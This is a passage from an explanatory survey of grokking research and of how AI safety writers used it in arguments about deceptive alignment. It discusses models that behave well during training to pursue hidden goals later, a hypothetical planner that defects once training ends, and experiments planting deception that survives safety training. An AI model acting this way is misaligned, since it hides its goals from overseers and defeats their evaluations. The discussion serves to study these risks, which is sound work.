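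Nanda trained small transformers on three more tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing repeated sequences of random symbols, and finding the one large number in a list. When the networks saw fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together in sudden drops, so there was a phase change without grokking. The networks grokked when he used weight decay and restricted them to 700 examples for addition, or 512 for the other tasks. He concluded that grokking occurs when a task that already has a phase change is combined with regularisation and limited data. Grokking also requires the right amount of data, and he found the figure of 700 by searching for the point where memorising and generalising were about evenly matched.

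Five-digit addition suggested that phase changes could be common in larger models without being visible. The answer has up to six digits, and the network learned each digit in a separate drop in loss, while the average loss over all six was only somewhat bumpy. Nanda conjectured that the smooth loss curves of large models are averages over many small phase changes. Shah had taken the same smoothness as a sign that language models learn by gradual merging. A smooth average fits both views, so choosing between them requires measuring individual abilities.

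The hypothesis still has to explain how a circuit gets started if its parts are useless alone. Pope had compared the growth of circuits to biological evolution, in which each step is useful on its own. Nanda thought this explanation was incomplete, because in sequences of random symbols, knowing the previous symbol does not by itself help predict the next one. He favoured the idea that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the ones that help. He cited work by Eric Michaud, who examined a network's starting weights along the directions that formed a circle at the end of training and found that the numbers were already arranged roughly in a circle.

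### Limitations

Nanda warned that the network was a toy model. A few circuits solve its task completely, and it has many more neurons than it needs, whereas a language model always has more to learn and must use its weights efficiently. That shortage of weights might act as a form of regularisation. His account also relied on terms he had not defined precisely, including "simplicity", "circuit" and even "memorising". He had worked out the algorithm for only one of the four tasks.

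Nanda had not worked out the memorising circuit. The weight-decay explanation depends on comparing how much weight two solutions need, but researchers had analysed only one of them. The evidence that memorising needs more weight is indirect, such as the fall in total weight and the runs with different moduli. Nanda also analysed the network as it was before another small, unexplained phase change at around epoch 43,000.

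Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. They could see the rotation circuit growing, but had no general way to predict when test accuracy would jump.

### What Nanda thought it meant for alignment

Nanda said he had done the project on holiday because the puzzle had caught his attention, and had thought about its relevance to alignment only afterwards. He doubted that grokking itself matters for large models. Models such as GPT-3 trained on so much text that they rarely saw the same passage twice, and repeating data can seriously harm their performance. If he was right, H3 and W3 were both doubtful for the language models of 2022. He later warned against reading too much into the result.

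Nanda was more concerned about phase changes. If most circuits form suddenly, new abilities may often appear suddenly too, perhaps including dangerous ones such as deception or a model's awareness of its own situation. Testing a model throughout training could catch deception if the model first attempts it while still bad at it, but would fail if the model went quickly from not attempting deception to being better at it than any human. He called this highly speculative. An ability like deception may need many circuits, and could develop gradually even if each circuit appears suddenly.

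The modular addition network gives some support to this worry, and also some hope of an earlier warning. Its test accuracy gave little sign of the coming change, while excluded loss showed it thousands of epochs ahead. But Nanda could calculate excluded loss only because he already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and someone watching for deception would need the measure before seeing the finished circuit.

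Nanda and colleagues saw three ways around this. Researchers might come to understand large models well enough to repeat the analysis on them, use small models as a guide to parts of large ones, or, failing both, find measures that work without anyone understanding the circuits. Progress has been limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It adds that researchers typically derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training.

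Nanda also said that loss alone may not show which mechanism a model is using. The memorising and rotation circuits can both fit the training sums almost perfectly. Similarly, a deceptive model has a reason to produce exactly the outputs developers expect from an aligned one, and would then have the same loss. He therefore argued for examining circuits directly.

The comparison is loose, because a few unseen sums can expose a memorising network, whereas a deceptive model could do well on new examples too. The two algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza* are a closer match. Both give correct answers across the table, so they have the same accuracy, but they differ in how confident they are on different sums. If an aligned model and a deceptive one had equal loss, weight decay would favour whichever needed smaller weights, but modular addition doesn't show which that would be.

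## 2022 to 2024: grokking in the argument that training favours deceptive models

At the end of August 2022, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that ordinary training will by default produce a deceptive model that behaves just as well as an aligned one. Hubinger uses grokking only as evidence that training produces the same model whatever happens along the way. He argues separately that this model is likely to be deceptive.

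### Three models that behave alike in training

A deceptively aligned model tries to look aligned during training, so its behaviour there cannot reveal the deception. Hubinger borrows a comparison from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, while others want control for their own ends and will say whatever gets them the job.

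If two models behave identically in training, the loss cannot determine which one training produces. That depends on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning everything that makes one solution more likely than another when both fit the data equally well. Hubinger thinks the network in his picture-sorting example uses colour rather than shape because the colour rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement.

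Alex Turner, another safety researcher, disputed this in the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Image classifiers similarly rely on texture more than shape, which Turner attributed mostly to the data. These classifiers often train on small random crops of photographs, which keep an object's texture but cut off its outline. With larger crops, Turner wrote, they reliably learn to use shape. Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias are both essential. That is true, but if Turner is right, designers can sometimes change which solution training favours just by changing the examples.

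In the talk, Hubinger assumes that designers will do a great deal of this. For instance, they could move the coin around the level so that an agent cannot succeed just by running right. With enough such variety, a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Hubinger describes three types of model that would meet this standard, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible perfectly.

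- An internally aligned model has the designers' goal built in. It resembles Jesus, who follows the Bible because he already wants what God wants.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its designers want and doing it. It resembles Martin Luther, who studies the Bible in order to obey it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated goal, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. It resembles Blaise Pascal, who obeys the Bible to stay out of hell.

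All three are general solutions because they would do equally well on new examples from the same source, but only the deceptive model is an unintended solution.

### Grokking as evidence that the route does not matter

Hubinger thought researchers understood inductive biases too poorly to say directly which model training would find, so he considered two extreme cases. Under high path dependence, early learning shapes the final model, while under low path dependence, training reaches the same simple solution regardless of what the model learns early.

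His evidence for high path dependence includes experiments that trained several copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data. Some copies generalised alike and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, repeating a run with the same settings can produce a capable agent one time and a useless one the next. Another paper found that results vary so much between identical runs that researchers could make a method look better by reporting only their best run.

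Grokking is Hubinger's first piece of evidence for low path dependence. He describes a network that learns random things for a very long time and then converges on the exact algorithm, so whatever it did in the meantime didn't matter. He also cites Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Both processes arrive at a given solution with similar probability, which suggests that the steps taken in training have little influence on the result. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but also took high path dependence seriously.

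Nanda's analysis from the same month shows that the long wait is not random. But his repeated runs give Hubinger some support, because the model learned the rotation method in every run.

A footnote to the grokking claim in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* records an exchange about weight decay. At an earlier version of the talk, an audience member had questioned whether grokking shows a preference for simplicity, suggesting that it might instead come from the tiny gradient that remains because the network is never completely certain of its answers. The audience member later asked a graduate student who studied grokking, and reported that the experiment used weight decay and that grokking doesn't happen without it. Hubinger agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible, but still took this as a sort of evidence for a built-in preference for simple solutions. He added that without weight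 decay there may not be enough of a gradient for anything to happen.

The exchange overstates the role of weight decay, because Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without it. If weight decay drives the change, grokking shows that training favours solutions with less total weight. In the next part of the talk, however, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. This leaves a gap in the argument, because grokking gives no evidence that the two measures would rank an aligned model and a deceptive one in the same order.

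### The case that the deceptive model is simpler

Hubinger pictures a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for working out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself. The length of its code is then roughly a sum:

length(model) = length(knowledge) + length(procedure) + length(goal)

He assumes that all three types of model need essentially the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ only in the last term.

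| Type of model | What its goal has to specify | If the designers' objective gets more complicated |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole objective | The goal gets longer |
| Corrigibly aligned | Where to find the objective, such as what a particular person says | The goal gets longer, but stays shorter than the full objective |
| Deceptively aligned | Anything the model could want in the long term, such as gold coins | The goal stays the same length |

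With a complicated enough objective, the deceptive model therefore has the shortest code. Hubinger also gives a looser version of the argument, based on counting models. There is about one way for a model to want exactly what the designers want, and there are several ways for it to have a goal that points to what they want. But a vast number of unrelated goals would lead a model to pretend to share the designers' goal.

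The argument is weaker when the training objective is very simple, such as predicting text, because a model could have that goal without much added complexity. In the comments, Hubinger put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% for GPT-style language modelling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

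The deceptive model needs extra computation to work out that behaving well serves its goal, so a preference for fast algorithms would count against it. Hubinger doubted that this preference would help much, because he thought it leads to poor generalisation. His evidence was double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls as networks get larger, rises to a peak near the smallest size that can fit the training data, then falls again. He took that smallest network to be the one a preference for speed would select, and it does worst on unseen examples.

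All of this applies if path dependence is low. Hubinger reached the same conclusion for high path dependence by a different argument. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals such as running to the right. Correcting them completely takes many small changes, each of which improves the score less than the one before. Meanwhile the model learns more about the world, including how its own training works, until its understanding of what the designers want is more accurate than its goals.

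Training could use that understanding by replacing the rough goals with a pointer to what the designers want. But even a slightly wrong pointer would lower the score. Hubinger compared such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. He thought gradient descent could more easily extend the rough goals far into the future. A model with long-term goals would have a reason to use everything it had learned about training to score well, so its score would no longer depend on what those goals were.

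Grokking therefore affects only how much weight each of the two arguments gets. Someone who rejected grokking as evidence could still reach Hubinger's conclusion through the argument about high path dependence.

### A premise shared with the optimists

Like proponents of the hopeful reading of grokking, Hubinger thinks that training tends to reach simple solutions and that this is why networks generalise. In his reply to Turner, he wrote that humans and AI systems must share much of this preference for simplicity, because anything that learns successfully from real data needs it. But he thought simplicity alone doesn't produce alignment. In effect, he accepts something close to H2, that gradient descent favours general solutions, and rejects H4, that the general solution is the intended one.

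Hubinger's argument also closely resembles the usual explanation of grokking. In his talk, training favours deception once the designers' objective is complicated enough, just as it favours rotation over memorising once the addition table is large enough. But Nanda and colleagues could change the size of the table and observe which solution the network learned, while Hubinger had no such experiment for goals.

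### How much simpler could it be?

Robert Kirk objected to the simplicity step in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptive model has to know what training rewards in order to behave well for strategic reasons, so its knowledge of the world must include the designers' objective and some way of referring to it. An aligned model with the same knowledge can use that reference as its goal, which makes the two models' goals about equally short. If the aligned model instead keeps the objective only in its goal, the deceptive model needs more knowledge than the aligned one, which cancels out the advantage of its shorter goal.

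Kirk doesn't mention grokking, and the objection would hold even if training always found the simplest model. Kirk also questions the argument about high path dependence. Extending a goal far into the future may not be a small change, because the model would need to be able to plan that far ahead.

In the talk, Hubinger had answered a similar question by saying that a deceptive model can work out the objective while running, so its weights do not have to store it. A corrigibly aligned model could do the same. The remaining difference is that the corrigible model has to point to what the designers want, while the deceptive model can point to something else. Hubinger thought that pointing correctly was difficult, because a model could easily end up pointing to something close but wrong, such as whatever a particular computer has stored.

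*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many weights a model could save by leaving honesty out of its goal. If a model with a trillion weights used 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept would take about a million weights. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save at most a millionth of the network. Even this estimate is too high, because a deceptive model also needs a concept of honesty to imitate an honest model.

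On this view, the important quantity is the number of extra weights a model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a label of 50 binary digits could pick out any one of them. Assuming one weight per digit, Carlsmith estimated that an aligned goal would need at most 50 more weights than the simplest deceptive one. He thought the extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do would probably matter more.

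These are rough estimates, and they depend on what counts as simple. Carlsmith mostly counts the weights an algorithm uses, because a network has a limited number of them. Hubinger also counts weights in his double descent evidence, but he treats having fewer of them as a sign of speed. The two uses don't strictly conflict, since Carlsmith is measuring a share of a network and Hubinger the size of a whole one, but they show how hard it is to match terms like "simple" and "fast" to anything researchers can measure in a real model.

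Carlsmith also noted that if training always found the simplest long-term goal, whatever route it took, that goal might have nothing to do with the training tasks. An agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that goal happened to be simpler. He was sceptical of such predictions.

He also pointed out that Hubinger's three types leave out a model that just wants a high score on the current task. Such a model would need no long-term plan to do as well in training as a deceptive one, and it would be a loophole solution wherever the scoring was flawed. Hubinger had dismissed this possibility fairly quickly, arguing that reward is hard to define in terms of things in the model's environment.

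### Carlsmith on grokking itself

Carlsmith, unlike Kirk, discussed grokking directly. He was wary of the term "path dependence" because Hebbar and Hubinger had used it for several properties that might not occur together. He preferred to ask separately whether different random starting weights would change the result, whether slightly different training settings would change it, and whether a process that could jump straight to any solution would reach a different one from gradient descent, which has to build its solution step by step.

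If networks always grok the same algorithm, that is evidence that the starting weights matter little. However, as Carlsmith argues in a footnote, it does not show that building the algorithm step by step makes no difference. Every run might reach the same algorithm because gradient descent can only put the pieces together in a certain order. He compares this to evolution, which seems to have trouble producing wheels. If evolution were rerun many times and never produced them, the results would agree, but this would not show that wheels were a worse design.

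This is a serious problem for Hubinger's use of grokking. In his argument for the low path dependence case, he compares finished models and assumes that training will reach the simplest one, however hard it is to build. That assumption concerns Carlsmith's third question, but the agreement between grokking runs is mainly evidence about the first.

Carlsmith guessed that the route training takes matters, and that this makes deception more likely. He thought a direct comparison of finished models probably favours those that aren't deceptive, because they avoid the extra reasoning deception requires. The main danger he saw was that a model might happen to acquire a suitable long-term goal early and then keep it. If path dependence were low, further training could gradually turn such a model into one that just seeks reward. Taking grokking as evidence of low path dependence would therefore make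 Carlsmith less worried about deception, while it leads Hubinger to the argument that training favours deception. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 25% that a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods would be behaving well largely as a way to gain power later.

### Belrose and Pope on counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked the version of the argument that counts models. Pope had proposed an explanation of grokking two years earlier. The essay doesn't mention grokking, though its main example also contrasts memorising with generalising.

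The essay applies the same reasoning to a case where the answer is known. Caballero and colleagues had trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Such networks generalise, even though almost every function that fits those 992 sums is wrong about nearly all the others. If the number of possible functions determined what a network learns, this one should have failed on unseen sums.

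Ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they are within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were close to perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on unseen ones. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks from ordinary training. In the essay's example, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on unseen examples. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible models does not help predict which one training will produce, and put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

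They similarly parodied the simplicity argument. A network could memorise its training examples and give one constant answer to everything else, which sounds simpler than following a real rule. This parody is less convincing because the network would still have to store all the training answers, and the grokking experiments suggest that, with enough examples, storing them takes larger weights than following the rule.

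The essay also argues that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A deceptive model would need to do the opposite, switching from good behaviour to bad in response to subtle signs that it could get away with it. This argument bears more directly on deception than the parodies do, though the essay covers it only briefly.

Hubinger replied in the comments that he had always meant to count programs, or settings of the weights, not functions. A simple rule can be written as a short program, which can then be padded to a given length in many ways with code that does nothing. Simple rules therefore have many more programs of that length than complicated ones, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. He thought this kind of count could still favour deceptive models. But it does so only if they are simpler, so his reply depends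 on the claim that Kirk and Carlsmith disputed.

Belrose answered that we can learn little about neural networks from theories about idealised programs. Hubinger accepted that such theory was difficult to apply to real systems, and pointed instead to his team's experiments. They had planted deceptive behaviour in language models and found that safety training failed to remove it from the larger ones. Turner objected that the experiments do not show whether training would produce deception in the first place. Hubinger did not use grokking to support his reply.

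A later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a more useful experiment, again with the agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to correct the habit. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but they would have been more complicated than going for the coin. Another commenter replied that this reassurance may not extend to a model capable of scheming, because such a model could have any goal and still fetch the coin during training.

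### The comparison that grokking leaves out

Grokking bears mainly on the first step of Hubinger's argument, the claim that training replaces its early solutions. It shows this only for some small networks, usually trained with weight decay. It doesn't bear on the second step. In grokking, the early solution fails on unseen examples and the later one succeeds, but the three types of model in the talk all succeed. Whatever makes networks abandon memorising therefore gives no direct reason to expect one type over another.

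A closer test would use a task with two general solutions that agree on every input from the training source but differ on other inputs. Researchers would start with a network that had learned the intended solution, make sure the unintended one needed less weight, and keep training to see whether the network switched. Modular addition cannot provide this test because its table contains every possible input. Researchers only began to compare solutions this way later.

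## Late 2022: grokking as a warning that early behaviour may be replaced

Hubinger's talk was about which model training produces in the end, but designers also have reason to worry about when a model changes. A network could behave well for most of training, pass its tests, and then lose the good behaviour when a new circuit replaces the one that produced it. This worry does not depend on Hubinger's claim that deceptive models are simpler, and grokking is the best-known case of a network changing its method so late.

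### A component that arrives late

In September 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger illustrated the danger with diagrams in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. In the simplest, a network ends up in the same state whichever of two features it learns first. In another, the outcome depends on the order. Learning feature A makes feature C easier to learn, learning B makes D easier, and the network cannot have both C and D. If C goes with corrigibility (trying to do what the designers want) and D with deceptive alignment, then finding C shortly before the end of training is good evidence that the final model will be corrigible.

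The most worrying diagram begins in the same way, with a network that seems to have settled on C or D. Then, late in training, another component, E, forms and destroys them both. Any safety property that came with C disappears, although it had looked stable. Elsewhere in the post, Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether "general intelligence circuitry" might develop late and wipe out earlier circuits because it handles more cases per weight. That circuitry would be one candidate for E, and the idea resembles Pope's account of grokking.

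Grokking is a minor part of the post. Hebbar and Hubinger list grokking-like phase changes as one possible cause of low path dependence, but they don't claim that large models go through them. They also say that a grokking-like path might lead from C to D, or back, if training did not stop first, so the two diagrams could show the same process stopped at different times.

### What a test halfway through training is worth

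Researchers might want to test a model midway through training because it is still simple enough to understand. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. Researchers would have to use the method early and hope that the honesty lasted, which is more likely if path dependence is high.

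Designers might also find a fault halfway through training and try to correct it by training the model on examples chosen to expose it. Hebbar and Hubinger worry that this would build only "shallow patches" that are poorly connected to the model's main machinery and that later training erases.

They thought high path dependence would also have disadvantages. Laboratories would have to copy each other's training procedures exactly to get equally safe models, and nobody could design a training process that reliably selects, say, the smallest circuit. They remained mostly agnostic and asked readers to run experiments.

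Modular addition only partly fits the diagram with the late component, because excluded loss revealed the rotation circuit long before test accuracy rose.

Such a warning may not always be available. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained networks to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of a simple model of magnetism. They made the networks grok by enlarging the starting weights. They could again see the network developing before its test accuracy rose in modular addition, but they found no sign of this in the magnetism task. They had to construct their measures by hand for each task, so they might have found something with a better measure, but nobody would have known in advance which one to use.

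Some evidence from language models suggests that early interventions can last. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that were first given safety measures, such as labels on unsafe text, at different points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. With ordinary sampling, starting 20% or 60% of the way through produced the safest models. Starting at about 20% also gave the best results after fine-tuning on harmless data. The amount of safety training alone cannot explain this, because models that started at the beginning had more of it. Starting at the beginning did work best with a sampling method that steers the output toward safe text. The effects of timing therefore survived some further training, though fine-tuning is usually far shorter than pretraining.

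### Runs that agree on loss and differ elsewhere

One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not than that all are alike. The commenter put reinforcement learning clearly in the first group, but said it is much harder to show that a process belongs in the second, because researchers would have to establish that two models behave alike on practically every input. Another commenter agreed, and added that designers should treat path dependence as something they can change. On this view, the late component in the diagram is a risk of particular training processes, and designers could look for a process in which early safety properties last.

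A third commenter offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Someone took the other side and gave an example of a small network, 500 neurons wide, learning to draw a boundary between groups of points. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights for only about the first 100 steps changed the boundary, and the change was still there at least 5,000 steps later.

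The same person argued that agreement between random runs does not rule out steering. Even if only one random start in a million billion leads to an outcome, a brief nudge early in training might be enough to reach it. The first bettor accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because the route makes no difference across ordinary training runs. So the two disagreed mainly about the term. Another participant proposed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours", and cited the experiments in which copies of BERT generalised differently.

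The demonstration is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a model early, but after the first 100 steps the network trained without regularisation, the most important factor in grokking. Nothing like weight decay was gradually removing the early solution. As another commenter pointed out, developers of large systems do use weight decay.

Later experiments mostly support the distinction between loss and behaviour. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to five existing ones, for language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went very similarly across random starts and data orders, except in a few outlying runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such runs assign to the next word. These probabilities first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly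 reconverged. They reconverged faster in larger models and never did in the smaller ones.

Averages like these can hide the fact that different runs learned different rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data could be formed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where English grammar requires moving the main one. Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starts on each mixture of training data. All the runs scored perfectly on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences that separate the rules, the runs that settled down ended near 100% or near 0%, and other runs kept swinging between the two. With some mixtures, the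 random start determined which rule a run settled on.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a similar split in networks that judged strings of parentheses. All of them made perfect judgments on data like their training data, but some had learned to count parentheses and others to check how they nest.

A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected the path dependence that matters most for safety to come from models influencing their own training data, as they do in reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that never tries an action never learns what would have happened. Grokking experiments use a fixed training set, so they can't show whether early habits would persist in this way.

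### A planner that takes over from a memorised policy

In *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, posted on 6 December 2022, a writer using the name orthonormal proposes a more specific late component. Orthonormal imagines an agent that has memorised a very complicated policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and continues training under some pressure toward simplicity. A planner, which notices regularities in its surroundings and works out how to reach a goal, could reproduce much of the memorised policy in less space. Writers on AI safety call such a planner a mesa-optimiser, because training, itself an optimiser, has produced another one inside the model.

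At first the planner might match the memorised policy only in a few easy situations. Letting it take over a set of situations S still makes the network simpler if

complexity(stored policy on S) > complexity(planner) + complexity(rule for recognising S)

The network needs to store the planner only once. After that, the planner can replace the stored responses for another set of situations whenever those responses take up more space than the rule for recognising the situations. A planner that was useful in a few places could therefore spread quickly. The same reasoning applies to the rotation circuit in modular addition.

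The planner's goal is a problem because many goals could lead it to choose the same actions as the old policy, which is what training selects for. In situations that training never covered, those goals could lead to very different actions, and the post calls the planner's preferences there arbitrary.

The post's illustration of grokking has no such gap. A network learns to predict the night skies of ten thousand star systems. It memorises them, then saves space by using epicycles and later Kepler's laws, until it can predict a system it has never seen. Kepler's laws hold in the new system too, so the general solution is also the intended one, but no comparable law determines what a planner should want in a new situation.

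In the rest of the story, the planner is so much better than what it replaced that it has spare capacity. It works out how training selects it and acts as though it shared the training objective. The developers see excellent performance and release the product. When the planner notices that the problems have changed and that training no longer selects it in the same way, it starts to pursue its own goal.

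The experiments showed that a network can replace stored answers with a more compact rule. The story needs a good deal more:

- The agent memorises its policy before the planner appears. This is easy with a few thousand sums, but much harder in a rich environment that keeps producing new situations. Orthonormal thought it would be more dangerous if the planner appeared earlier, before the agent had overfitted, but then there would be no long-established solution for it to replace.
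- The planner takes less weight than the policy, and gradient descent can build it in small steps. The gradual takeover is meant to explain the second part. Nobody had measured either.
- The planner has a lasting goal of its own. The rotation circuit has nothing like one.
- It has spare capacity to think about training, and keeps it. Here the story is in tension with its own mechanism, because the pressure that removed stored answers once they were no longer worth their weight should also remove reasoning that doesn't improve the score.
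- It can recognise when training is over, and its goal then leads to something harmful.

Orthonormal saw some of these weak points, including that a planner with only a small advantage, or one competing with other planners, would have little room to consider anything but its task. Orthonormal argues that a large advantage is likely by comparing the planner to early humans, who went from small tribes to a global civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards once they could accumulate knowledge.

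Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on the modular addition network, replied that he didn't think the grokking work "actually provides a mechanism". He wrote that the settings that produce grokking differ materially from those used to train large language models. He thought grokking hinted at something more basic, that simple general solutions often exist but need many parts of the network to line up first. This would make a late planner possible without making it likely. He also noted that nearly all the stories in which training produces an optimiser because it is simpler than memorising predated Nanda's analysis, so they had not needed grokking.

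*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) supports Chan on the difference in settings, observing that grokking is typically limited to small algorithmic datasets. Orthonormal had instead expected larger models and more data to make grokking stronger and faster. But in the 2022 arithmetic experiments, more data shortened the delay, and a network without a delay has no long early stage of good behaviour that it could later lose.

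### When the first solution already works

In grokking, the solution that disappears generalises poorly. Chan pointed to a paper that describes grokking as slow patterns that generalise well overtaking fast patterns that generalise poorly, a claim he said nearly everyone in the field believed. A safe early behaviour that holds up on new examples already generalises well, so its replacement would be different from what happens in grokking.

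Failing on unseen examples can't be what gets a solution replaced, because gradient descent never sees those examples. But the two are connected. Memorising fails on unseen sums because it stores each answer separately. According to Nanda and colleagues, this is also why its complexity grows with the training set. The complexity of a safe rule that already generalises doesn't grow in this way. A more compact rule might still replace it, but modular addition gives no reason to expect that one exists.

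In other experiments, networks did replace a rule that already passed ordinary tests. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the same question-forming task as Qin and colleagues. Accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kind levelled off early. Average accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules kept rising long afterwards, from below 40% when earlier researchers would have stopped training to between 80% and 90%.

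This is much closer to Hebbar and Hubinger's diagram than modular addition is, though here the late change gave the networks the grammar their designers wanted. The change also seems to have a different cause, since the weights grew throughout training, whereas in Nanda's network they shrank as the rotation circuit took over. The change was not inevitable, because very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never made it.

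A late change can also remove something useful. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each input included labelled examples of the same character, so a network could either copy the label from there or recall it from earlier training. The networks first learned to copy, which also worked when the labels changed. With much longer training they lost this ability and relied on recall, while the training loss kept falling. Copying had been enough to solve the training task completely. An earlier study missed the change because it stopped training at 500,000 steps.

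Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. A penalty on the squared weights, which is usually credited with causing grokking, here seemed to prevent the change and preserve the early solution. The change was also gradual. In a simpler version of the task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the early and late strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and a test with swapped labels tracked the shift from one to the other.

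## 2022 to 2026: is grokking an artefact of poor training settings?

Both uses of grokking treat the long delay as a clue to how training works in general. But researchers soon found that they could create or remove the delay by changing a few settings. If grokking happens only with poor training settings, it may be a poor guide to the carefully tuned systems that both sides want to predict.

### A narrow band between learning and memorising

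In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained small networks under many combinations of settings and sorted the runs into four "phases". They counted a network as having learned a set of examples once its accuracy on them passed 90%, and gave each run 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Learned the training examples? | Learned the unseen examples? | Delay between the two |
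|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and the best-known run by Power and colleagues would count as memorisation here.

Most of the runs used a simple network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 9. It gives each number an adjustable position on a line, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14. If the positions are evenly spaced, 5 and 9 give the same total as 6 and 8, so the decoder also outputs 14 for 5 + 9, even though that sum was not in the training data. Each pair of training sums with the same answer pulls the positions toward even spacing. Liu and colleagues calculated that when the network trains on less than about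 40% of the possible sums, there are usually too few such pairs to determine the spacing, and their experiments showed a threshold at about the same percentage.

Whether the network generalises promptly depends on how fast the decoder learns relative to the positions. A fast, flexible decoder can fit the training sums while the positions are still jumbled, which leaves little pressure to order them. A slower or more constrained decoder can't fit the sums until the positions line up. When the researchers varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking occurred in a band of settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation. They took this to suggest that grokking is an undesirable result of badly chosen settings. In a transformer that added modulo 53, a high dropout rate cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps, and grokking disappeared.

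### The size of the starting weights

Later that year, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the delay to the size of a network's weights. Training begins from random weights, and standard software sets their size. The researchers multiplied all these starting weights by a constant and measured what happened to the total size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

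They found that networks above a certain size could fit the training examples almost perfectly, while the loss on unseen examples was lowest near one intermediate size and rose on either side of it. A network that starts out too large therefore finds a memorising solution close by. Its training loss is then almost zero, and only weight decay or some other regularisation moves it on. If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing still acting, the size shrinks exponentially from its starting value w₀, and the time t it takes to reach the good size w_c is

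t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

The wait is therefore inversely proportional to the weight decay, as it roughly was in modular addition. The starting size matters less, since starting at eight times the good size makes the wait only three times as long as starting at twice the good size.

A simple test trained one network to imitate another, randomly generated one. When the imitator's weights started at twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little weight decay, and sooner with a lot. When its weights started at half the usual size, it always generalised quickly.

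The researchers could then produce grokking on ordinary tasks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they did so by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights, in some runs ninefold. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted those reviews within 100 steps and began to improve on unseen ones at around step 1,000, though less sharply than in arithmetic. A network that predicted a property of molecules also showed a delay when its starting weights were three times the usual size. None of these tasks produced grokking with the usual starting weights, and with much more data, enlarging the weights could not produce it in the film reviews or the molecules.

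They could also nearly eliminate grokking. When they started a transformer on modular addition with slightly smaller weights and held the total size of the weights constant, accuracy on training and unseen sums rose almost together.

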